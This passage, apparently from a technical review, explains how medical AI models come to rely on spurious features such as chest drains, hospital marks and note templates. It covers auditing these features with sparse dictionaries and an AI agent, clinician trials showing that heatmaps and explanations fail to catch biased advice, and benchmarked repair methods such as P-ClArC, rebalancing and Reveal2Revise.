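Here t runs over the tokens and s is the log-odds of death. If a feature is active in one token with activity 2, and the score rises by 0.3 per unit along its direction, the attribution is 0.6. This approximates the exact effect of removing the feature:

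A_j ≈ s(h̃) − s(h̃ without feature j)

The exact calculation needs a separate run for every feature, whereas the approximation takes one forward and one backward pass. Mu and Chen checked the approximation on 30 notes with about 180 features each. The average rank correlation between approximate and exact effects was 0.976, so the approximation is very good at finding the features with the largest effects. It is less accurate at estimating the size of those effects, with an average relative error of 0.38. Even a feature's exact effect can be small when another feature carries the same information.

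The attributions are only as informative as the features' names, and some of the names look wrong. Mu and Chen list "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of chronic lung disease, among the features that raise predicted risk most. Its example passage is "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, drainage", which looks like the standard list of reasons for a discharged patient to call the hospital. Another feature, which lowers predicted risk, is supposed to represent whether the patient had major surgery, but its example passage is the section heading "major surgical or invasive procedure". So the suppression may have missed a feature that represents part of the note template but has a medical name.

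In their longer list, the feature that most raises the predicted risk represents a soft abdomen, a normal finding. It may reflect a style of note or a kind of patient, and its name isn't enough to tell which.

Agreement between runs does not rule out such errors, because the labelling model can repeat the same mistake. It gave the same answer about artifacts in all three runs for 88% to 93% of features. It also judged 71% to 80% of all features to be related to death, a generous standard that keeps many features from being suppressed. The researchers acknowledge that labels from clinicians would be a better check.

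The ten passages that activate a feature most strongly can also hide a mixture of meanings. A feature may respond strongly to one phrase and weakly to several unrelated ones, and the weak responses can affect more patients. An auditor should read passages from the whole range of a feature's activity, as well as some where the feature is inactive but its name suggests it should be active.

### Asking an agent to find the chest drain

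Fel and colleagues used a dictionary to find a shortcut they knew was there. They took 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert, half from patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half from patients with neither. A linear output trained on the activations of RAD-DINO, a frozen network for X-rays, could therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly from the drain. They tested the output on 100 other patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain.

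The researchers trained a dictionary of 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with and without pneumothorax. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10. One version was asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and gave 24 features a score of 8 or more. Another was asked only whether the feature marked something other than evidence of pneumothorax. It scored 38 features at 8 or more, including some for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the black border of the image. The second version is closer to a real audit because nobody told the agent to look for drains.

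The researchers then used the high-scoring features to divide another 600 X-rays into those with and without the suspected equipment, and calculated up to eight directions that separated the groups. They left RAD-DINO's activations intact and retrained the output with an added penalty:

loss = diagnostic error + λ × (∇s · v)²

The penalty is zero when moving the activations along v does not change the score, and the same idea applies to eight directions. Ordinary training gave 33.3% accuracy in the worst of the four groups, which shows the output relied heavily on the drain or something that accompanied it. Training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty that used the agents' directions matched or exceeded 56.0%. When the researchers instead used drain labels to find a single direction, both the penalty and methods that erase the direction from the activations closed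 most of the gap between ordinary and balanced training.

Constraining the features changed the errors in the expected way, which is stronger evidence that the network uses them than a list of suspicious features would be. But with 25 patients per group, each patient shifts a group's result by four percentage points, so the claim that this method outperforms balanced training is weak. A result of 56% is also poor for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

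The procedure also relied partly on drain labels, although the agents did not see them. The researchers had chosen the 600 X-rays so that drains were equally common with and without pneumothorax, and they selected the settings by accuracy in the worst group of a labelled validation set. A hospital that did not know about the drains could not take either step.

### Features that are missing or have no name

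A dictionary may have no entry for the feature that matters. Suppose a small clinic's label appears in one token in 10,000, and leaving it out adds 1 to the squared error for that token. The average error rises by only 0.0001, so training may not give the label one of the 8,192 entries. The auditor can check for such gaps by training a probe to predict the hospital from the unexplained part, h − ĥ. If the probe succeeds, the absence of hospital features from the dictionary is weak evidence that the network doesn't rely on the hospital. The auditor can also replace h with ĥ and run the later layers to measure how much of the network's performance depends on what the dictionary leaves out.

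Other features will be in the dictionary, but clinicians will not be able to interpret them. In the CAST dictionaries, the labelling model could link only about half of the features to a diagnosis code. The rest include sensible findings such as walking independently, so the lack of a code is no reason to suspect that a feature is spurious. A diffuse image texture may be even harder to interpret, because a radiologist may see nothing in common among the ten images that activate the feature most strongly.

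An auditor can test a feature without knowing what it represents. If the feature's activity differs greatly between hospitals among patients with the same diagnosis, and subtracting it changes their predicted risks, the network relies on something that varies by hospital. That could be image texture from the scanner or a real difference in how sick the patients are. X-rays of the same patients from two machines would help to tell these apart, because the texture changes while the patients' disease stays nearly the same.

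## Why clinicians and developers miss spurious features

Clinicians and developers can both miss a spurious feature because each sees only part of a model's behaviour. A clinician has one patient, a score and perhaps a heatmap, and must decide what to do next, while a developer has thousands of scores and outcomes but no patient to examine.

### Heatmaps that pointed at body fat

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the best-known experiment on clinicians, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They tested whether a heatmap would help clinicians notice that a model was relying on the wrong thing. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Each worked through written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure,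 which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they made separate judgments about whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present.

The researchers presented the first two cases without a model's predictions to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. In a ninth case, according to The Hospitalist, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

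MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* lists three model biases, and each participant encountered one of them. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third for COPD whenever the X-ray had been through a certain image filter. The heatmaps showed the fault by highlighting areas of low bone density for the model that relied on age, and body fat for the one that relied on body mass index.

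| Condition | Accuracy | Change from no model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by about 2 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may still have a useful benefit, but they did not undo the harm. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the heatmaps were obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the predictions.

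Most of the harm came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, as expected, since the models' bias always added a diagnosis. Accuracy on the biased diagnosis alone probably fell by more than the 11-point average, because the trial's registered definition of accuracy counts all three diagnoses for each patient and only one of the three predictions was biased.

The participants took a web survey, were younger than average, and were not radiologists, who might understand a heatmap better. They also had only three cases in which to notice the bias.

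### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Later trials have mostly found that explanations make people more willing to follow advice but affect their ability to tell good advice from bad much less. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians, including Jabbour's. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no change and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explaining wrong advice made clinicians trust that advice less.

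*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports the most encouraging recent trial, which tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over a plain diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

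Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice fit that conclusion poorly. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format of the advice | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

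Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain diagnosis. The reasoning did much better than a list of five diagnoses, but only because the list did so badly. Its gain over a plain diagnosis seems to come from radiologists accepting correct advice more often and from GPT-4 being right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, against 75% otherwise. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant, although a regression that adjusted for correctness still favoured it.

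*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same imbalance. Explanations raised the share of participants who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 153 primary care doctors a model's diagnosis of skin disease, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation. Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy under any of these conditions. This does not necessarily mean that they resisted it, because their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases when they worked without the model, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

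The same study gave 623 people with no medical training an easier task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole. Compared with a bare prediction, a written explanation improved their accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the model was right (13.4 against 8.6) and reduced it by a further 6.5 points when the model was wrong (21.1 against 14.6). The model was right in ten of each person's twelve cases, so explanations helped on average:

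(10/12 × 4.8) − (2/12 × 6.5) = +2.9 points

A spurious feature concentrates a model's errors in particular patients. Suppose the model is right for only half of the patients who have an unusual skin marking. If the effects stay the same, the explanations lower accuracy for that group by about 0.9 points, while still raising it overall. A trial that reports only average accuracy would not show the drop.

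Clinicians can also miss a model's error when its explanation is mostly correct. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with a model that was right 70% of the time. Written explanations made them rely on the model too much, and adding a heatmap reduced this. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the model was wrong, an explanation full of errors helped participants notice, but a mostly correct one misled them into agreeing. A network that relies on a hospital's mark can easily produce this misleading combination of a wrong diagnosis and an accurate description of the lungs.

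In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading explanations lowered the accuracy of 111 medical students, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that explanations of wrong predictions led some members of the public reading radiology reports to change a wrong first answer to the right one.

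### What a clinician can notice at the bedside

Clinicians miss spurious features partly because an explanation that points to a medically sensible place looks like sound reasoning. In interviews reported in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fitted their own mental model. A senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

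Plausibility can't fully explain why clinicians miss spurious features, because the heatmaps in Jabbour's trial highlighted medically irrelevant areas. Some participants may not have known how to read the heatmaps, and others may have supplied a medical reason themselves. Obesity raises the risk of heart failure, so a doctor who sees body fat highlighted could take it as a sensible clue, without realising that the model predicts heart failure for every obese patient.

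Clinicians also have good reason to follow a model that is usually right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the model on 499 images. They accepted its diagnosis for 395 of them and were right in 379 of those cases. When they rejected its diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 33 of 104 cases. Anyone who got feedback like this would learn to defer to the model, and would then struggle to notice the rare case in which it relied on an irrelevant feature.

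*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up radiologists' trust in AI. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the suggestions were simulated, the experiment measures the readers' trust but not the performance of a real AI product.

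Users notice a flawed model more easily when it is often wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students the output of a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and their trust in it fell during the study. A model that relies on a spurious feature may be right on 95% of patients, so users may see too few errors to lose trust in it.

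Time pressure makes checking harder. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports a widespread concern that clinicians will rely too heavily on models when they are rushed or overworked. This is plausible, but most of the trials here are surveys and provide little evidence about behaviour on a busy ward. Training may not prevent overreliance either. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT still scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones.

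Even a careful clinician with plenty of time sees too few patients to notice many spurious features. Suppose a model gives false alarms to 10% of healthy patients in general but to 20% of those whose X-rays come from one machine. Among 20 healthy patients from that machine, a doctor would see an average of four false alarms instead of two. But a model without this fault would produce four or more in about 13% of such groups, so four would give the doctor little reason to suspect a problem. Among 2,000 healthy patients from the machine, an auditor would see an average of 400 false alarms instead of 200, a difference of about 15 standard errors. The doctor would also have to know which machine took each image and which alarms were false.

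Clinicians can protect their judgement to some extent by forming it before they see the model's answer. Xu and colleagues found that showing the model's answer first usually increased the share of participants who were right only when the model was right. Among doctors, the largest increase, 19 points, came with written explanations. That measure also counts doctors who would have missed the same cases anyway, so it overstates deference. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* suggests making users commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which performance was better when the advice came first, so the best order isn't settled.

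### Why developers do not look

Developers have data from thousands of patients, which clinicians lack, but a high test score gives them little reason to look for spurious features. If a programming error lowers the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.60, a developer will immediately look for the cause, but a spurious feature that raises it from 0.75 to 0.85 looks like an improvement in the model.

Ordinary development can even select for spurious features. Suppose a developer gets an AUROC of 0.82 using X-rays with the corners cropped off, and 0.86 using whole X-rays. Developers normally keep the higher-scoring version. If the extra 0.04 came from a hospital's mark, the developer has chosen a model that relies on the mark. Repeating this over dozens of decisions about image size, missing values and inputs favours whatever leaks the most information about the outcome, without anyone intending it.

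Reading the database's documentation would have been enough to catch the published models that used discharge codes. Other spurious features escape a careful audit because the auditor tests only attributes that somebody has thought of and recorded. Testing more attributes helps, but it also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 200 harmless attributes and each has a 5% chance of looking suspicious, about ten will need investigation.

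People who use explanation tools may still miss a spurious feature if they don't already suspect one. In the larger user study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants without a warning did not clearly reject a classifier that relied on a spurious signal, although many had trained models before. They had not built the classifier themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about professional developers.

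### The smear test and the healthy heart

Investigating one odd association can take days. In Modern Descartes' *Deep Learning on Electronic Medical Records is doomed to fail* (2022), an engineer who worked on models of medical records describes finding one while reading through the 100 most important weights in a logistic regression. A cervical smear was consistently one of the strongest signs that a patient would not have heart failure.

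The engineer spent two days trying to understand why the model linked smears to a lower risk of heart failure. The data processing might have been broken, women who have regular smears might be wealthier or healthier than average, or the model might have found something new in medicine. The link was due to age. Doctors do not recommend smears for women over 65, and heart failure typically begins at around that age, so the model could use a smear in the record as a sign that the patient was probably younger.

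A hypothetical example shows how strong such an effect can be. Suppose 1,000 women under 65 have a 1% risk of heart failure and 1,000 older women have a 5% risk. Suppose also that 30% of the younger women and 2% of the older women have had a recent smear, which has no connection with the heart.

| Group | Women with a smear | Expected cases | Women without a smear | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
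| Under 65 | 300 | 3 | 700 | 7 |
| 65 and over | 20 | 1 | 980 | 49 |
| All | 320 | 4 (1.25%) | 1,680 | 56 (3.3%) |

Women with a smear have less than half the risk of women without one when all ages are combined, but the same risk within each age group. A developer can find that age explains the difference by comparing women of the same age, but has to suspect age first. If a difference remained within narrow age bands, wealth or general health might explain it, but many records contain no good measure of either.

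Age is a legitimate predictor of heart failure, so the smear carries useful information, but it is a poor substitute for a date of birth. A model that relies on it could underestimate the risk of a 70-year-old who has had a smear for some other reason, and its predictions could change if the screening guidelines did.

People who know the ward can solve some of these puzzles in minutes. The same engineer describes records in which a blood oxygen level of 0% went with good outcomes. Nurses had left the sensor off patients who were obviously well, and the software recorded the missing readings as zeros. A developer with only the data file would have trouble guessing this, and with a large network would not have a list of 100 readable weights to start from.

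### What a hospital can check in a model it has bought

A hospital that buys a model without its weights or training data can run only some of the checks described so far.

| Check | What it requires | Can the hospital do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare performance within departments, machines and years, or on matched patients | Scores and the hospital's own records | Yes |
| Change one input and rerun the model | A way to submit altered inputs | Only if the supplier allows it |
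| Calculate gradients, probe layers or train a sparse autoencoder | Weights and internal activations | No |
| Find attributes that predicted the outcome in training | Training data, or detailed tables from the supplier | Not without the supplier's help |

Scores alone can reveal a lot, as the tests of Epic's original sepsis model showed.

The lack of access to training data is harder to work around, because the hospital doesn't know which associations the model could have learned. For example, most of the sick patients in the training set might have been X-rayed on a brand of machine that the hospital does not own. No test on the hospital's existing X-rays would reveal that the model treats that machine as a sign of disease, and the false alarms would begin when the hospital bought one. A table from the model's supplier showing how common the disease was among patients X-rayed on each machine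 would have warned the hospital. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that US regulators announced rules in December 2023 requiring more transparency about how developers train clinical decision tools. This kind of disclosure addresses the problem more directly than a heatmap for each patient.

### Should explanations be required?

The case for requiring explanations rests on human oversight. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* argues that oversight works only if clinicians can understand how a system reaches its output. The University of Michigan notes that US Food and Drug Administration guidance similarly calls for a model's logic to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

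Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations of single predictions cannot give clinicians this assurance and that rigorous validation is a better route to safety. The trials support their doubts about explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from the research that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

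The preference for validation is only partly justified, because validation at a new hospital does not reveal a shortcut that also works there. For example, researchers found a link between asthma and a low risk of death from pneumonia by reading a rule a model had learned. Validation would not have revealed the problem at any hospital that sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

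*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that transparency can be counterproductive, citing the 9.1-point fall in Jabbour's trial. But that figure compares a biased model with heatmaps to no model. Participants did about 2 points better with heatmaps than with the same biased models alone. The trial shows that heatmaps were a weak safeguard, but it gives no evidence that they did harm.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining a network afterwards, and she disputes that such models must be less accurate. The asthma rule is good evidence for her view, because it came from a readable model. The smear test partly supports her view too, because the regression made the odd association visible, although understanding it took two more days. A readable formula also helps only people who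 are allowed to read it. Epic's original sepsis model was a regression, yet it performed poorly before treatment.

Her proposal is most practical for tables of measurements, whose inputs already mean something to a doctor. For images, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, object that readable models often can't handle so much detail. Attri-Net offers an alternative to both a short formula and an opaque network by drawing a map for each disease and predicting from the map. Its last step is readable, but people must still judge whether the map shows disease or a scanner's mark.

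Borra and colleagues defend explaining a network after training, partly because they argue it lets physicians detect reliance on artifacts. Jabbour's trial is strong evidence against this for physicians looking at one patient at a time. The argument is better for auditors, who can sort thousands of heatmaps into groups and then test any suspicious feature by removing it. Researchers found the blue padding around aeroplane photographs by grouping heatmaps in this way. Requiring a heatmap beside every prediction would not require anyone to group the heatmaps or test the features.

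## Removing a spurious feature and checking the result

Once an audit has shown that a model relies on a spurious feature, the developer can remove the feature, restrict the model to a narrower use, collect better data or abandon the model.

Removing the feature makes sense when it won't predict the outcome where the model will be used, as with a hospital's mark. If the feature is informative for only one purpose, as antibiotic orders are for planning beds, it makes sense to restrict the model to that purpose. When the feature and the disease almost always occur together, as in the thermal breast images, the developer needs better data to train a repaired model and check it. If a follow-up cutoff causes the problem, the developer needs data with longer follow-up. The developer should abandon the model if better data can't be obtained or a simpler model predicts the outcome equally well.

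### When the feature carries real risk

Deciding whether to remove age and sex is harder, because they can be causes of disease as well as shortcuts. Suppose a disease affects 5% of older patients and 1% of younger ones, and a certain finding on a scan multiplies the odds of disease by 10 at any age. An older patient with the finding then has a risk of 34%, and a younger one has a risk of 9%. If the two age groups are equally large, a model that cannot use age gives both patients a risk of 24%, which is too low for the older patient and too high for the younger one.

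The data may still exaggerate the effect of age. If the sick patients came from a geriatric ward and the healthy ones from a student clinic, a network would learn far too strong a link. The developer can deal with this by training the network on data in which the disease is equally common at every age, so that its score reflects only the finding, and then adding age back with a formula:

log-odds of disease = log(10) + log-odds of disease at the patient's age

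For the older patient, the log-odds are 2.30 − 2.94 = −0.64, which is a risk of 34%. The rates for each age can come from the population the model will serve, and anyone can see how much weight age gets. The formula assumes that the finding changes the log-odds by the same amount at every age.

The same reasoning applies to sex. The link between sex and disease in the data should match the link among the patients who will use the service. If 95% of the men in a dataset have fluid around the lung and only 5% of the women do, the problem is in the dataset.

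### What each repair assumes

Deleting or masking an input is the simplest repair, but it removes the spurious information only if no other input carries it. In the KDD Cup data, at least one other input carried the same information as the patient number. A mask over part of an image must also leave any signs of disease uncovered.

Rebalancing changes how often each combination of disease and feature appears in training. If only 5% of the training images show women with fluid or men without it, the developer can repeat those images until sex no longer predicts fluid. This requires a record of each patient's sex and enough different images in the rare groups, because a network trained on eight images repeated 50 times mostly learns to recognise those eight images. Two variants use the same records. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer on a small balanced set,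 which assumes that the earlier layers already detect the disease. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to whichever group has the largest error.

A developer can also penalise a model during training for relying on the spurious feature. Right for the Right Reasons adds a penalty when the gradient is large inside an area that someone has marked as irrelevant. It therefore needs a mark on every affected image and cannot handle a feature such as a change in brightness, which is not confined to one area. RR-ClArC instead penalises the gradient along a direction in the activations, much like the chest drain penalty described earlier, and works only if that direction represents the feature.

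P-ClArC edits a finished network. It replaces each patient's activation along the feature's direction with the average for patients without the feature:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + (z · v)v

where h is the patient's activations, v is the direction and z is the average. If the directions for "bright image" and "enlarged heart" overlap, this removes part of both. CAST, the method for clinical notes, subtracts dictionary features and carries a similar risk.

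Disentanglement tries to keep disease information and the spurious feature in separate parts of the network. The last layer has two parts, z₁ for predicting the disease and z₂ for predicting, say, sex. Training minimises

½ (disease error + sex error) + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The method assumes that D really captures dependence and that the two kinds of information can be separated at all.

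### A benchmark with the link reversed

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several of these repairs on two medical tasks. One was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. The other was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) on retinal scans, with simulated scanner noise as the spurious feature. The researchers created this noise with an image filter. They selected the training images for each task so that the spurious feature matched the diagnosis in 95% of them.

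They then tested each network on the original test images, on a balanced set with no link between the feature and the disease, and on a set with the link reversed. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from z₁, where chance is 50%.

| Repair | X-ray AUROC, balanced | X-ray AUROC, reversed | Sex recovered from z₁ | Retina AUROC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
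| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 |

Adversarial training uses a single shared layer instead of two parts, and trains it so that a second output fails to predict the patient's sex. The last four rows use different versions of D. Distance correlation compares the distances between patients in z₁ with their distances in z₂, and is zero only if z₁ and z₂ are independent.

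On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best disentanglement methods. Distance correlation helped very little on its own but worked well with rebalancing. The combination took 3 minutes to train, compared with 52 minutes for mutual information. On the retinal scans, it was clearly better than rebalancing alone.

Maximum mean discrepancy did badly, which Müller and Berens suggest may be due to its sensitivity to how the features are distributed. A simpler possible reason is that the measure, as they used it, checks whether z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, and two identical copies of the same information would meet that test. With rebalancing added, the classifier could recover the retinal filter from z₁ 96% of the time, but the network's AUROC on the reversed set was 0.93, so the network had largely stopped relying on the filter.

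The repair methods helped less when the spurious feature was more weakly linked to the diagnosis in the training data. On the retinal scans, they helped only when the feature matched the diagnosis in about 90% of cases or more. On the X-rays, some methods helped when it matched in 70% to 85% of cases. A hospital whose data has a moderate imbalance should therefore expect smaller gains than those in the table. Müller and Berens also gave every method correct labels for the one spurious feature that mattered, and a real developer may not have those labels.

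### Repairs with only a few useful patients

In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender found SpRAy unreliable for sorting images into groups. They also tested five repairs under much harsher conditions. In the breast tissue data, the training set had 800 images, with only eight in each rare group. The spurious feature was the difference in colour between images from two hospitals. In one version, each hospital supplied almost all the images of one class. In the other, only the cancer images came almost entirely from one hospital. The ovarian follicle data had 1,507 images, and the smallest group had 93 training images.

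One of the repairs, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates images that are missing from the training set. A generator alters each image until the network's diagnosis changes, and a teacher judges whether the disease itself has changed. If only the colour has changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of diagnosis and feature. The repairs that needed group labels had the correct ones.

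| Repair | Tissue, both classes skewed | Tissue, cancer skewed | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistent method because it came first on six of their nine datasets. But only one of those six was medical, and on one set of tissue images CFKD brought no improvement. Unlike the other methods, CFKD also had help from a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert who always knows what an altered image shows. Delzer and Bender themselves could not tell from the altered tissue images why CFKD had failed.

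Choosing the settings was a problem for most of the repair methods. The validation set for the tissue images had only two images in each rare group. A network that classifies half of such images correctly has a one in four chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 equally poor combinations of settings and their results are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will get both right. Methods with many settings, such as RR-ClArC, make it more likely that the developer will pick a combination that did well by luck.

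DFR failed for a different reason on several non-medical datasets. The network had already memorised the few balanced images meant for retraining, so its error on them was close to zero and retraining changed very little. DFR did much better on the follicle images, where the balanced set had 372 images.

When the researchers used SpRAy's group labels for the follicles instead of the correct ones, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, lower than with no repair.

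### Reveal2Revise, step by step

Most of these repairs start from a feature that someone has already found and labelled. Reveal2Revise combines finding the feature, labelling it and correcting the model in one loop. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied it to skin photographs (ISIC 2019), images of the digestive tract (HyperKvasir), chest X-rays (CheXpert) and electrocardiograms (PTB-XL). Some artifacts were already in the data, including rulers and plasters beside skin lesions and pacemakers on X-rays. The researchers inserted others into one class of each dataset. For example, they added a black circle resembling a microscope's border to 20% of the melanoma photographs.

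1. **Reveal.** Software groups the images by their attributions, as SpRAy does, or groups the network's units in a similar way, and a person inspects the groups. Grouping by the attributions of internal units revealed photographs with rulers, which were scattered when the software grouped ordinary heatmaps.
2. **Model the feature.** From a few images with the artifact, software finds its direction in the activations, then ranks all other images along that direction. A person checks the top of the list, corrects the labels and repeats the process. This turned up pacemakers and rulers that the existing labels had missed. Software can also use the direction to draw a mask over the artifact.
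3. **Revise.** The developer applies a repair, such as a gradient penalty or P-ClArC.
4. **Evaluate again.** The developer compares accuracy on clean test images with accuracy after inserting the artifact into every test image, and measures how much attribution the artifact still receives.

The choice of layer matters in the second step. In one network, the direction for pacemakers separated images with a pacemaker from those without at an AUROC of 0.70 in an early layer and 0.98 in a later one. The first step can miss a very common artifact because the artifact no longer looks unusual. The researchers had added static noise to half the heart tracings of patients with a thickened left ventricle, and those tracings did not stand out as a small, unusual group. A method that describes the network's typical strategies, instead of looking for unusual ones, did find the noise.

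The table shows the results for one network design, ResNet50, before and after applying a version of P-ClArC that edits the activations only when the artifact seems to be present. This method requires no retraining.

| Images and inserted artifact | Accuracy without artifact, before and after | Accuracy with artifact everywhere, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, black circle | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.28, 0.60 |
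| Digestive tract, timestamp | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.60, 0.92 |
| Chest X-ray, extra brightness | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.76 |

The edit restored most of the accuracy lost to the timestamp and the brightness without reducing accuracy on clean images. The accuracy gap remained large on skin photographs, although the circle may hide part of the picture as well as mislead the network. RR-ClArC, which retrains the network, narrowed the gap further on all three datasets. Ordinary P-ClArC sharply reduced accuracy on clean X-rays in another network design. Pahde and colleagues think it also removed medically useful information that the network represented in nearly the same direction as brightness.

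Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the fourth step, as the heart tracings show. Adding the noise to every test tracing lowered the unrepaired network's accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94, but it raised the share of patients wrongly flagged as having a thickened ventricle from 0% to 43%. Accuracy was averaged over the 23 conditions the network predicted, so an error on one condition in 43% of patients lowers it by just 0.02.

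These repair results concern inserted artifacts, so the researchers knew exactly which examples contained them. If a model relied on pacemakers, the developer would first have to decide whether to remove that feature, since people who need a pacemaker often do have heart disease.

### Masking the word "discharge"

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repair a network that read notes on 1,956 planned spine operations at one hospital and predicted which patients would go home the next day. 438 of them did. SHAP values showed that the network relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc". A note saying "anticipate discharge tomorrow" mostly repeats a decision that staff have already made.

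In the training notes, the researchers masked words that had high SHAP values and appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms. They then retrained the network with the same settings and tested both versions on unmasked notes.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

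For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the retrained network found 57 instead of 68 and raised about 29 false alarms instead of 43. Cho and colleagues describe it as more cautious and better calibrated, and accept worse ranking performance in exchange for removing invalid features.

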